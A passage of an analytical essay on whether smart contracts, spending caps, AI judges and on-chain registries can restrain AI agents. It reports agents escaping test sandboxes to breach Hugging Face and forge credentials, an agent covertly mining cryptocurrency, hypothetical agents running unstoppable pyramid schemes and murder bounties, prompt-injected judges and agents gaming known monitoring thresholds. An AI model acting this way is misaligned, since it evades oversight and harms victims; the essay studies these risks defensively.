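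How large should a cap be? Airre and Lijour treat this as a trade-off. If the budget *b* is small, the agent keeps having to ask for approval, and they model that cost as *αb*^(−*β*), where *β* lies between 0 and 1. If it is large, more money is at risk, at a cost of *λb*. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the cheapest budget:

*b* = (*αβ*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

With *β* at one half, an eightfold rise in the cost of exposure should cut the budget to a quarter. No firm will know these constants precisely, but the general relationship is still useful. A firm that halves its exposure by noticing trouble sooner can raise its cap, but not double it.

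### Vincent and keys that sign only after a check

Spending limits in a wallet contract work only on blockchains that support such contracts. Vincent, Lit Protocol's toolkit for agent developers, instead applies the limit at the signing stage. Blockworks' *Onchain AI agents move from demo to deployment* reported Vincent's early-access launch.

Vincent splits a private key into shares, and signing requires several of them. The shares stay inside secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor designed to hide their contents even from the machine's operator. When an agent requests a payment, the enclaves first check it against a policy on a blockchain, which may include a spending cap, an allowlist, a time window or a limit on how often the agent can act. They sign only if the payment passes. The agent never holds the key, so an attacker who took over the agent could not steal the key from it.

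Vincent has the advantage of working across blockchains, since any of them will accept a valid signature. David Sneider, a co-founder of Lit Protocol, told Blockworks that the team was building examples for Bitcoin and Solana. But Vincent's limit takes effect when a payment is signed. Ethereum's validators check the firm's cap themselves, whereas with Vincent the receiving blockchain checks only the signature and accepts a valid one whether or not the policy allowed the payment. If an attacker extracted enough shares to sign, the cap would no longer apply and the attacker could take the whole balance.

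Users therefore have to trust the makers of the enclaves, the software that runs inside them, and whoever wrote the app. Sneider said that developers create the policies for their own apps and users then adjust them, so a user can't tighten a rule that the developer never offered. Vincent also leaves developers to handle several risks of decentralised finance, such as acting on an out-of-date price. It produces proof of each success and failure, but these records stay in the developer's app, so an owner who wants to check on her agent has to get them from the developer.

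David Johnston, who maintains the code of Morpheus, an open-source agent project that uses Lit, told Blockworks that building on Lit was safer than writing one's own less-tested version. That is plausible, though Johnston had already chosen Lit. He added that the usual attacks on decentralised finance would still apply.

Sneider also wants Vincent to manage passwords and the keys that give software access to online services, so that agents can log in to ordinary apps as well as make payments. Passwords are harder to limit than signatures, each of which authorises one payment of one amount. A login may let the agent do anything the account allows until someone ends the session.

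## The view that smart contracts are one part of a larger system of oversight

The firm's wallet can block an overpayment but not a payment for a worthless dataset. Some researchers accept this limit and want to combine smart contracts with other safeguards, such as AI models that inspect the work and registries that record each agent's past behavior. People would keep the authority to intervene.

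*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out a detailed version of this view. It defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of many limited agents that trade skills with one another. Tests of each agent alone would miss it, and there might be no clear moment when it arrives. The paper therefore proposes supervising the market in which the agents trade.

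That market would be a sandbox, a controlled environment connected to the internet and to real financial systems only through monitored gateways. Smart contracts are one of 27 mechanisms in the proposal, which fall into four layers: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The design assumes that no single measure will be enough, so it relies on different measures failing for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss one bad task in ten. If they fail independently, one bad task in a thousand gets past all three. If the same trick fools all of them, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single check.

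### One task, from offer to payment

The paper gives the example of a financial report that no single agent could write. One agent coordinates, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. Suppose the firm wants such a report on a supplier before placing a large order, and its purchasing agent offers an outside coordinating agent 300 USDC for it.

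The outside agent must first show a cryptographic identity that the market has tied to a legal owner. Its registered role, such as "data analyst", determines which databases and tools it can use. For a high-stakes task, the agent also locks a bond in a smart contract, say 1,000 USDC. The contract for the job sets the price, limits computing power, and bans the agent from reading the firm's customer records.

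When the report arrives, the contract checks whatever can be reduced to numbers or yes-or-no facts. The computing happens off-chain, so the contract relies on an oracle even to enforce the limit on computing power. The contract cannot check whether the report's conclusions follow from the supplier's accounts, so Tomašev and colleagues add an AI judge, a model that decides whether the work meets the contract's terms and sends the contract its verdict. If the work passes, the contract releases the 300 USDC; otherwise it blocks the payment and triggers oversight. If an independent AI overseer also finds that the agent was malicious or negligent, the contract pays the bond to the firm or to an insurance pool.

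The paper also proposes that a person verify financial transactions before they affect the outside world. That would be reasonable for one report, but hard to sustain for an agent that makes purchases all day.

Withholding payment comes too late to prevent some harms. If the outside agent copied the customer records, it still has them after the contract refuses to pay. Access controls have to prevent the copying, and the bond is there to make it unattractive. Let *P* be the payment, *S* the bond, *p* the chance that the checks catch a cheat, and *g* what cheating is worth to the agent's owner, who keeps that gain either way. Leaving aside the cost of the work, an honest owner receives *P*. A cheating owner receives *g* + (1 − *p*)*P* − *pS* on average, so cheating pays when

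*g* > *p*(*P* + *S*)

If the checks catch half of all cheats, cheating pays only when the gain exceeds 650 USDC. If they catch one in ten, that threshold drops to 130, and the bond would have to rise to 6,200 to bring it back to 650. The bond therefore deters less cheating when the checks are weak. The bond also works only if whoever decides to cheat minds losing the money, and a misaligned agent may not care about its owner's stake.

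### Who supervises the judge

One objection is that the scheme gives people two AIs to supervise instead of one. Unlike the spending cap, the judge also has to read what the agent writes, and a report could contain hidden instructions to approve it.

Tomašev and colleagues answer this in a footnote, where they write that judges need robust protection against manipulation, should come from independent bodies, and should undergo strict performance assessments.

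Independence reduces conflicts of interest, because a seller can't run the judge that grades its own work. But an independent body might use the same underlying model as the seller, so the judge could share the agents' weaknesses. An assessment would show how often the judge errs on a set of test cases, but an attacker looks for the cases where it fails and repeats them. The paper doesn't test any judge or set an acceptable error rate, and its conclusion says that many of its measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

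The judge's mistakes are also much easier to notice when it fails good work than when it passes bad work. When it wrongly fails a piece of work, the contract triggers oversight and someone can correct the mistake, but after a wrong pass the contract pays without alerting anyone. If a judge wrongly passes ten tasks a day and people re-examine a random 5% of all passes, they will find about one of these mistakes every two days. Random checks can therefore reveal that a judge is unreliable, but the contract still pays for most of the bad work.

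The proposal puts people above the judges. Several independent entities would have the authority to investigate and intervene, perhaps through certified professionals. But the paper concedes that a highly capable system might manipulate human reviewers or overwhelm them with more transactions than they could check. Weaker AI systems might help oversee stronger ones, though the paper says this needs more research. Supervision of the judges therefore depends on institutions, and the paper warns that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture the central infrastructure. Whoever captured it could then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

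Smart contracts also make it hard to keep oversight rules secret. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any threshold they know about, so they want the triggers for intervention hidden, as in a financial audit. A smart contract's code is public, which suits terms that both sides should know, like the price. The hidden triggers would have to be checked somewhere else, and everyone would have to trust whoever checked them.

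### Protecting a model that makes decisions for a contract

Ari Juels, chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, and Laurence Moroney, an AI advocate at Google, had already considered how an attacker might fool such a model. In *AI Safety for Smart Contracts Is AI Safety for the World* (2024), an article for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, they imagine a ticket seller named Alice whose smart contract uses a language model to decide on refunds. A customer sends a refund request ordering the model to follow every instruction and pay out $10,000. If the model obeys such requests, Alice could soon be bankrupt. Even without an attacker, the model might start rejecting refunds it used to grant if its maker retrained it on local ticketing laws, and Alice would not know why.

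Juels and Moroney propose three kinds of authentication. An identifier would specify exactly which model is running and in what environment. The contract would accept only trustworthy inputs, such as links to weather and airline websites, instead of customers' own words. Users would have to show credentials or pay, making abusers easier to filter out. They note that oracles can already verify that data came from a particular web server.

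The first of these would be most useful for the firm's AI judge. With a fixed identifier, the firm would know that the model judging its report was the one that had passed the performance assessment. But a fixed model keeps its flaws, so an attacker who found a phrase that fooled it could keep using that phrase until someone replaced the model. Restricting the inputs would help less, because the judge has to read a report written by the agent it is judging.

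The article's title claims much more than its argument supports. Most of the text is about protecting contracts from unreliable AI. Juels and Moroney say only at the end that blockchain infrastructure can bring new safety and reliability tools to AI in general, and they give no worked example. Like Nazarov, Juels had a commercial interest in the conclusion. The warning by Marino and Juels about agents' access to smart contracts came a year later.

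### ETHOS, a proposed registry with enforcement

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes overseeing AI agents for as long as they operate, whereas a judge looks at one piece of work at a time. Its framework, ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), would register agents on a global blockchain so that no single government or company would control the process.

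ETHOS sorts agents into four risk classes by their autonomy, the complexity of their decisions, their adaptability and their potential impact. It would ban agents that pose severe threats, such as those built for mass surveillance. High-risk agents, including medical and financial ones, would face audits and continuous monitoring. Moderate-risk agents, such as those used for customer service, would have to follow rules on disclosure, privacy and bias, while the makers of minimal-risk agents could certify their own products. The boundaries between classes are hard to draw. The paper puts personal assistants in the lowest class, yet its example of why consumers might need insurance is a personal assistant that makes a large payment by mistake. ETHOS acknowledges that fixed classes may oversimplify.

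A hospital's diagnostic agent, for instance, would count as high-risk. If it passed an audit for bias, a certifying body would issue it a soulbound token, a certificate on a blockchain that its holder cannot transfer. The auditor would not need to see patients' records, because it could rely on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Oracles would then report on the agent's performance. If the agent fell below a benchmark, a smart contract could move it to a stricter class or revoke its certificate. Regulators, developers, ethicists and users would vote on the benchmarks, and experts' votes could count for more in their own fields.

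ETHOS also includes a way to settle disputes. Chaffer and colleagues imagine a disaster relief agent that favours large cities because deliveries there are cheaper, and so neglects remote communities. Someone would file a complaint, and independent verifiers would examine the blockchain's record of the agent's inputs and decisions. A smart contract would then carry out the ruling, such as a fine or a limit on the agent's access to data.

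As with Carlson's licences, enforcement would work only on money the contract already held and on databases that checked the blockchain. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an agent scored above 90% on a fairness test, but people would still have to decide whether the test measured fairness. The permanent record is also a privacy risk, because the paper's examples of what to log include medical records. The paper proposes encrypting sensitive data, but if someone obtained the decryption key years later, nobody could delete the record.

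Chaffer and colleagues list reduced human intervention as one benefit of automatic enforcement. For human supervision, this is a drawback unless people have time to object before the contract carries out a ruling.

Most of the components existed separately in 2024, including oracles, zero-knowledge proofs, and organisations that vote by smart contract, but the combined system had not been built. The paper describes the system as conceptual, says that it lacks empirical validation and concedes that some parts may be incompatible. It suggests starting with pilot programmes in a single industry, such as finance.

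### ERC-8004, a registry in use

A simpler registry is already running under *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed Ethereum standard meant to help agents find and assess other agents they have never dealt with. The project's website lists authors from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*.

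The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores scores from clients. The validation registry holds verdicts from independent checkers, who might rerun a job or verify a cryptographic proof. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later version of the proposal, also lists "trusted judges" among the possible validators, so an AI judge would fit here.

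Other smart contracts can read the scores. The firm could replace its wallet's allowlist with a rule that a seller's average score must be at least 80. Its agent could then buy from new suppliers without waiting for an employee to approve them, but the limit on who receives the money would be only as reliable as the scores.

The first two registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In late April, *Contract addresses + ABIs*, documentation from the blockchain infrastructure company Quicknode, listed the validation registry only on test networks. In May, Quicknode still described the standard as a draft.

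The identity registry records little about what is behind an identity. In the official discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's identity does not include the language model it runs. A seller could earn good scores with a strong model and then switch to a cheap one. Juels and Moroney wanted a model identifier to reveal this sort of change. The identity is also a transferable token, so its owner can sell it along with its scores. Registration does not require proof of the owner's legal identity, which Tomašev and colleagues treat as a condition of entry to their market.

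### What the registries contain

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and score on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They also looked for Sybil behaviour, in which one party uses several accounts to pose as many parties.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
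| Reviewers flagged for Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of more than 173,000 registrations led to a live service. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the reputation registry, in its current form, cannot serve as a signal of trust. Reviewers measure different things, such as uptime or success rate, so an average of their scores may be meaningless. A single extreme score can also move the average, and few reviews are tied to a transaction that anyone can verify. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. A firm that required an average score of 80 would therefore be easy to cheat.

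In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) found similar problems among the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on launch day. Only 72 had a description that Liu could retrieve and read, and one address had submitted 645 of the 980 reviews. Liu cautions that such patterns do not prove malice. Common labels on the reviews included "liveness", so some may have come from automated services that check whether an agent responds.

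Ethereum's standard acknowledges some of this. It says that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputations of fake agents, and it expects other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. The firm would then have to decide which of those services to trust.

Validation is the part of ERC-8004 closest to the AI judge, but Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the main networks, so they had no verdicts to study. Under Ethereum's specification, the owner or operator of the agent under review must request the check and name the validator. A seller could choose a lenient one, so a careful buyer would count only verdicts from validators it already trusted.

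A further draft, ERC-8294, would let a network of validators do the checking instead of a single address. 林 (2026) reports in the Chinese-language news article *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* that whoever requests a check could set the number of validators and how many separate operators they must come from. Separate operators may still run the same AI model. The draft, which was under review in June 2026, leaves each network to set its own rewards and penalties.

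## The view that smart contracts make AI harder to supervise

In every arrangement described so far, people write the contract and an AI works under it. But an agent can also write its own contract and put it on a blockchain, where people can't change it. Marino and Juels develop this worry in a position paper first published in July 2025 and revised in 2026, arguing that access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates kinds of AI harm that don't arise when an agent pays through a bank.

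This view rests on four properties of blockchains. No central authority approves payments, so nobody can halt one or freeze an account. The record is permanent, so nobody can take back a payment or delete a contract. Accounts are pseudonymous, identified by an address rather than a name. And strangers can trade without trusting each other, because the contract pays the seller automatically once the seller meets its conditions. Blockchain users usually see all four as advantages.

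### A pyramid scheme with no off switch

Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme in the form of a smart contract. Nobody told it to defraud anyone, but fraud is a quick way to reach the goal.

In a simple version, each newcomer would pay 100 USDC, and the contract would send 90 to the member who recruited them and 10 to the agent. Members profit only if they recruit at least two people. If everyone recruits exactly two, just over half the members are always in the newest layer and have received nothing. In a scheme ten layers deep, that is 512 of 1,023 people, and the agent has collected 10,230 USDC.

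If the operator finds out and shuts down the agent's server, the agent stops but the contract still works, because every node has a copy of the code and runs it whenever somebody pays in. The victims can't get their money back unless the people who received it choose to return it. If the operator doesn't find out, the agent can spend the proceeds. At 30 USDC a day for a rented server, 10,230 USDC would keep it running for 341 days. Marino and Juels call this kind of harm *autonomy*, meaning that people may be unable to stop an agent from using the blockchain or to undo what it has done there.

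This is Nazarov's argument with the roles reversed. His premise was that an AI cannot forge a signature or change the contract, but neither can people when the agent writes the conditions. A pause function helps only if the agent included one and gave a person its key.

The two cases are not fully symmetrical, because people have courts, police and physical control of most computers. The agent also has to store its private key somewhere, and an operator who finds the key on the server can copy it and move the agent's remaining money. These advantages only help if people know which agent is responsible and where it runs.

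### Hidden authors and automatic bounties

Marino and Juels call the second kind of harm *anonymity*. In their example, investigators see the pyramid scheme on the blockchain but can't trace it to the agent that wrote it, so they can't shut the agent down before it launches more. They may not even know that an AI wrote it. In that case nobody could count how many such schemes agents were running, and regulators would have little basis for deciding how strict to be. An agent that raised money by ordinary trading would be even harder to notice, because its trades would look like everyone else's.

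The third kind, *automaticity*, comes from trade that doesn't require trust. In a prediction market, where people stake money on future events, the agent bets its proceeds on the deaths of politicians. It then publishes a second contract offering a bounty for killing them. A criminal has good reason to distrust an employer whom he can't identify or sue, but he can see that the contract holds the money and will release it. The bounty might still attract takers long after someone had shut down the agent. Honest people could help without knowing it, for example by renting computers to an agent they took for an ordinary customer.

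Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain one way a contract could verify that a crime had taken place, using vandalism of the Washington Monument as their example. The vandal first records a sealed description of a distinctive detail, such as a red balloon tied to the monument, and unseals it after the crime. An AI model compares the detail with news reports, an oracle passes the verdict to the contract, and the contract pays. The model does the same job as the AI judge in Tomašev and colleagues' market, except that the client is a criminal.

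To counter this, Allen and colleagues recommend that the model refuse, but they note that a request to check whether an article mentions a red balloon looks harmless by itself. The model would have to see the contract's code to recognise the request's purpose. Even then, somebody could set up a rival oracle service without such checks.

Their survey comes from IC3, a research consortium that began in 2015 and has thirteen member universities, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026). Juels co-edited the survey, so it is not independent support for his paper with Marino. Still, his post at Chainlink Labs gives him a commercial reason to play down these risks.

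### Three incidents

Marino and Juels offer three incidents as early evidence, but none involves an agent launching its own contract. The incidents are stronger evidence that agents go wrong when cryptocurrency is involved than that people can't stop those agents.

The Lobstar Wilde case began in February 2026, when Nik Pash gave an agent a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* identifies Pash as an OpenAI employee. In a post on X quoted by HODL FM, Pash wrote that he had also told the agent to "make no mistakes." Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and gave some of it to the agent, ForkLog reports. When an X user asked for 4 SOL to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR, about 5% of the supply.

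According to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, Pash said that a session reset had wiped the agent's memory and that the agent then misread its balance. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that observers suspected a decimal or interface error instead. Estimates of the loss vary from about $250,000 to $442,000 in news outlets to $450,000 in Marino and Juels. The recipient got only about $40,000 for the part he sold. Marino and Juels write that the price of SOL rose 32% afterwards, but Whale Alert reports that rise for LOBSTAR.

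A spending limit would have helped if it had covered LOBSTAR, but not if it had covered only SOL. Pash could hardly have set a limit in advance for a token that didn't exist yet. A limit in dollars would have needed a reliable price for a token only days old, and outside estimates of its value differed by a factor of nearly two. The firm's wallet uses the safer design, in which the agent's key can move only one named token.

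The AIxbt theft is closer to the case wallet limits are designed for. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the agent, which posts market commentary, lost 55 ether after an attacker gained access to its dashboard. The account's maintainer said the attacker had used malicious prompts to reach the agent's "simulation wallet". The Block left open whether the incident was a scam or an exploit. People paused the dashboard and moved to new keys, but the ether was already gone. With a cap of $500 a day, the attacker would have needed about 200 days to take the same amount, assuming they could not first raise the cap from the dashboard.

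In the third case, a spending limit would have done nothing. Marino and Juels, citing a paper by the researchers involved, report in one sentence that an agent under development at Alibaba opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining earns coins by doing computing work for a blockchain. It uses electricity and processor time, not tokens, so there is no payment for a wallet to check. A firewall that blocked unfamiliar connections would have been more useful.

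This case matters for the firm too, because an agent can create a blockchain account by generating a random number, without anyone's permission. Even if the firm limited its own wallet perfectly, it might never learn that its agent had opened another wallet and was earning money into it.

### Agents that nobody can shut down

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that people cannot shut down. Someone might deploy one on purpose, perhaps with a wallet and social media accounts, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its sandbox and copy itself elsewhere.

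The survey lists the belief that a wallet makes an agent unstoppable as a common misconception. It separates two meanings of "autonomous" that sellers of agent wallets tend to confuse: deciding for itself what to do, as many agents already largely do, and continuing to run when people try to stop it, as a smart contract does. Most agents lack the second kind of autonomy because their models run on servers that somebody can switch off. A wallet only lets an agent make payments without asking for approval each time, which ordinary financial software can also allow.

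To be unstoppable, an agent would have to run somewhere that no single person could switch off, or make copies faster than people could find them. The survey cites experiments in which models copied themselves on the machine they were already running on. In other tests, models could do many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers, such as renting machines and writing self-spreading programs, but they struggled especially with identity checks and did not complete the whole sequence. Those results apply to the models tested, and the survey stresses how quickly agents are improving.

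An AI agent can't easily open a bank account, but it can pay in cryptocurrency without one. It could then use a cloud company that asks only for payment, though one that asks for a passport would still be an obstacle. For this reason Marino and Juels want evaluators to treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in its own right, alongside skills such as hacking. An agent with money can buy much of what it can't produce itself, including stolen passwords, disinformation campaigns and servers for its copies.

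AI agents may also find somewhere to run more easily than before. Marino and Juels point to a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network made up of secure enclaves. Developers can run agents on the network instead of on one company's server. An enclave should also keep the agent's key out of the operator's reach, so the operator could no longer copy it.

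It is unclear whom the authorities would pursue. Allen and colleagues explain that US financial rules mostly apply when people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an agent that holds its own keys and pays other agents directly may never make such an exchange. American prosecutors have charged the operators of mixers, services that hide who paid whom, arguing that keeping such a service running amounts to running a business. An agent that nobody directs may have no operator to charge. The survey leaves open how anyone could reliably detect and stop such an agent.

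### Where people can still step in

Marino and Juels concede that blockchains are less lawless in practice than the four properties imply. Stablecoins are the best example. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, and its rival Tether can freeze tokens, and according to Allen and colleagues they do so in response to sanctions requests. If the agent's pyramid scheme took payment in USDC, Circle could put the contract's address on a deny list, so that the contract would still exist but could no longer collect payments.

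The power to freeze stablecoins weakens the argument considerably for agents as they now work, because x402 and similar payment systems run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, according to Allen and colleagues. But an agent could avoid Circle by writing its scheme to accept ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. The funds stolen from AIxbt were in ether. Marino and Juels add that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, so the power to freeze them evidently has limits.

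Exchanges are another place to intervene. An agent usually has to convert cryptocurrency into dollars in a bank account through an exchange, which can demand proof of identity or refuse to pay out. But some exchanges enforce identity rules poorly or operate from countries that have none. An agent that pays for its servers in cryptocurrency may not need dollars.

The blockchain's public record gives investigators limited help. After the Lobstar Wilde transfer, observers could see that the recipient had sold some of the tokens, and for how much, but they could follow only an address. Investigators often learn the name behind an address only when the money reaches an exchange that has checked its customer's identity, so tracing depends partly on exchanges.

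Contracts can also include stop functions, as the firm's wallet does, but an agent running a fraud has no reason to add one that people could use. As a last resort, a blockchain's participants can agree to roll back the record. Marino and Juels note that this has happened at least once on Ethereum. Participants are unlikely to agree to another rollback over a single pyramid scheme.

Nearly all of these remedies depend on a company or a key holder who can overrule the blockchain's ordinary rules, and blockchains were designed to work without either. Circle could freeze the firm's 10,000 USDC as easily as the agent's, whatever the wallet's code allowed. This is probably a good trade-off for a firm that mainly wants to keep its agent under control, because the daily cap still holds and someone outside the firm may be able to stop stolen money from moving. It is a worse trade-off for people who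 favour smart contracts because no company can interfere with them, since they can't also count on a company to stop a rogue agent.

Marino and Juels consider two broader objections. One is that fears about AI error, misuse and misalignment are exaggerated, or that better training will solve these problems. If so, the risks here shrink in proportion. The other is that these crimes already happen on blockchains and only the culprit is new. People have already run pyramid schemes as smart contracts, and the paper cites a conviction in New Zealand over a cryptocurrency pyramid scheme. Marino and Juels answer that agents work at a larger scale, make mistakes of their own, and may gather money as a step towards some other goal. The New Zealand case suggests another difference. A court can punish a person even if nobody can delete the contract, but if the culprit is an agent that nobody can identify,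 the authorities can do neither.

### The safeguards the critics want

Juels nevertheless says that combining the two technologies well could make AI more secure and reliable. In the University of Bern's *Crypto x AI, AI x CRYPTO* (2026), which announced the IC3 survey, he makes this point and compares combining them naively to "soldering Jell-O". Several of the safeguards he and Marino propose are themselves smart contracts.

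Marino and Juels want researchers to study limits on how much money agents receive and spend, multi-signature wallets that need a signature from a person or a more trusted agent, and stop functions for contracts that agents publish. Supporters of code-based limits already recommend the first two. Both sides therefore prefer a capped wallet to an uncapped one, but they disagree over whether giving agents wallets at all creates more danger than the caps remove. Marino and Juels also suggest reversible transactions, which would have helped in the Lobstar Wilde case, though somebody would have to decide which payments to reverse.

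Allen and colleagues add a circuit breaker, which suspends an agent's permissions when its spending speeds up abnormally. They prefer such controls to reputation scores because a bad score comes only after the harm is done. If the breaker on the firm's wallet tripped at the third payment within ten minutes, it would stop a careless thief early. But a patient thief could read the rule in the public code and make only two payments every ten minutes, so the firm should still plan for the largest loss its daily cap allows.

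Marino and Juels want developers to test agents before release to see whether they tend to create fraudulent contracts, hide their transactions or trade on the dark web. They would test every agent for the ability to use blockchains, even those without a wallet, because an agent may learn to use one anyway. They also propose watching agents' known accounts and looking for patterns in other accounts that suggest an AI is in control.

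Spending limits and shared signatures bind only the wallets that have them, so they don't restrict an account that an agent has opened for itself. A stablecoin issuer's checks, however, apply to every account that holds the token. Marino and Juels suggest that such platforms could require evidence of human approval, perhaps a fingerprint or face scan in a phone app, before allowing an unusual payment. They warn that agents might deceive people into approving payments without checking them. An agent with enough money could also pay someone to scan their face.

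## Which actions and which rules a smart contract can check

A smart contract can fail to restrain an AI agent in two ways. The agent may do something that doesn't need the contract's permission, such as sending an email. Or the contract may allow something the agent's owner would have refused, such as paying for a worthless dataset. Supporters and critics disagree about how much of an AI's conduct falls into each category.

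### Five things an agent might do

A smart contract can block an action only if the machine that carries out the action checks the contract first. Only the blockchain's nodes can move the firm's USDC, and they run the wallet's code before doing so, which lets that code block a payment. A mail server checks a password but not the blockchain, so a contract cannot stop it from sending an email.

| What the agent does | What it needs | Does a contract stand in the way? |
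|---|---|---|
| Pays a supplier from the firm's wallet | An order that passes the wallet's code | Yes |
| Rents computers | An account with a cloud company and a way to pay | Only if the money comes from the wallet |
| Publishes code | A login to a website that hosts code | No, unless the firm puts its own login behind a contract |
| Persuades a person | A way to send messages | No |
| Enters another firm's systems | A password, or a flaw in the software | No |

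The contract limits what the firm pays for computers, not how many the agent uses. The agent could also rent computers on a free trial, through somebody else's account, or with money it had earned in its own wallet.

The firm could lock up the login to its code-hosting account and release it only when a smart contract allows it, much as Vincent does with signing keys. The agent then could not publish under the firm's name without permission, but it could open a free account in a few minutes and publish the same code there. Publishing a smart contract is almost as easy, since any account with a little ether can pay the fee.

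In both cases the contract protects a particular thing, such as the firm's money or its account on a website, but doesn't rule out a type of action. This is enough when the harm is the loss of that thing, but not when the agent can get the same result using something else.

Persuasion is the hardest of the five to control with a smart contract. A firm could make its mail server wait for on-chain permission before sending each message. The contract could then count the messages, but it could not determine what they would lead readers to do.

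### The break-in at Hugging Face

Several incidents in 2026 tested the last row of the table. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) says it had weakened the models' usual refusals for the test and had given them no direct internet access. The agents found a way online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and tried to get them from its database. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

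A spending limit would have made no difference, because a contract that blocks payments doesn't stop an agent that can get services without paying. The agents used one outside account to relay their traffic and another to store data. An ordinary customer would have rented these services, but the agents took over other people's accounts. They also used free public websites. OpenAI mentions no purchases.

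Requiring an on-chain permission for internet access would not have stopped the agents either. A device on OpenAI's network would have had to read the permission and block any traffic that lacked it. OpenAI's network already restricted that traffic, and the agents got through using a flaw that nobody had known about. The blockchain would have accurately recorded that no permission existed, but the traffic would still have gone out.

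Hugging Face could have encrypted the answers and kept the decryption key behind a contract. This is more promising, because an intruder who copied the database would have got only encrypted text. But somebody has to decrypt the answers to use them, and an intruder who controls that computer can read them there. Intruders also look for keys. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Another OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. A wallet's key stored among those secrets would have been exposed too.

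Sabin reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A contract that controlled the test's permission to run could have revoked it at the first alarm and ended the test early. Ordinary software could have done the same, since OpenAI owned both the alarm and the computers. In either case, every false alarm would also have stopped the test.

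The break-in is poor evidence of how often agents attack outside systems, because OpenAI had assigned these agents to find and exploit security flaws. It does show that smart contracts can't check every harmful action, because what OpenAI calls an unprecedented cyber incident needed no signature that a contract controlled. This doesn't contradict Nazarov, who claimed only to limit actions that need a signature. According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during tests.

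### Running the AI itself on a blockchain

A more radical proposal is to run the AI itself on a blockchain, along with everything it might use. Each step the AI took would incur a fee, so a hostile AI would run out of money, or at least slow down enough for people to notice and switch to a version of the blockchain without it. No single party, however clever, could overrule the rest of the network.

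A language model would run very slowly in an Ethereum smart contract because each block can hold only a limited amount of computation. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and charges 3 units for an addition and 5 for a multiplication. A small language model with a billion parameters does roughly a billion of each for every word, or piece of a word, that it writes. That comes to about 8 billion units, not counting the gas for reading the parameters. If a block holds 60 million units, one word would take 133 blocks, or about 27 minutes, even if the network did nothing else.

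At that speed, everyone involved, including the model's owners, has a reason to run it off the blockchain. A copy writing 100 words a second on a rented server would be 160,000 times as fast. The blockchain would also make the model easy to copy, because every node needs its code and data to repeat the computation. If the nodes checked a mathematical proof of the computation instead, the model would already be running on an ordinary computer.

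An off-chain copy would be powerless only if no useful machine took instructions from outside the blockchain. Defenders of the idea can reply that all money and services would be on the blockchain, but blockchain nodes themselves exchange messages over the ordinary internet. The copy could use at least that connection, and it could ask a person to act for it. It could also trade, since many people buy from companies whose owners they dislike and would probably buy from an AI they distrusted if it offered something they wanted.

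If an AI did stay on the blockchain, its operator could not switch it off, for the same reason that nobody can switch off a pyramid scheme written as a smart contract.

### Rules that come down to data

When an action does need a contract's permission, the protection depends on the rule the contract applies. Nazarov concedes that no contract can settle whether a house is the right shade of blue, but he thinks people will build a sensor for any fact they want badly enough. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that insurers already fly drones over building sites to see how many workers are wearing hard hats, and void the policy if too few are. The sensor doesn't have to be infallible. Two people who make a contract about the weather can agree beforehand to accept whatever three weather stations report as true.

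This works well if the sensor measures the thing people care about. The insurer cares whether the site is safe, and hard hats are only a sign of that. A site with loose scaffolding would keep its insurance as long as everyone wore a hat.

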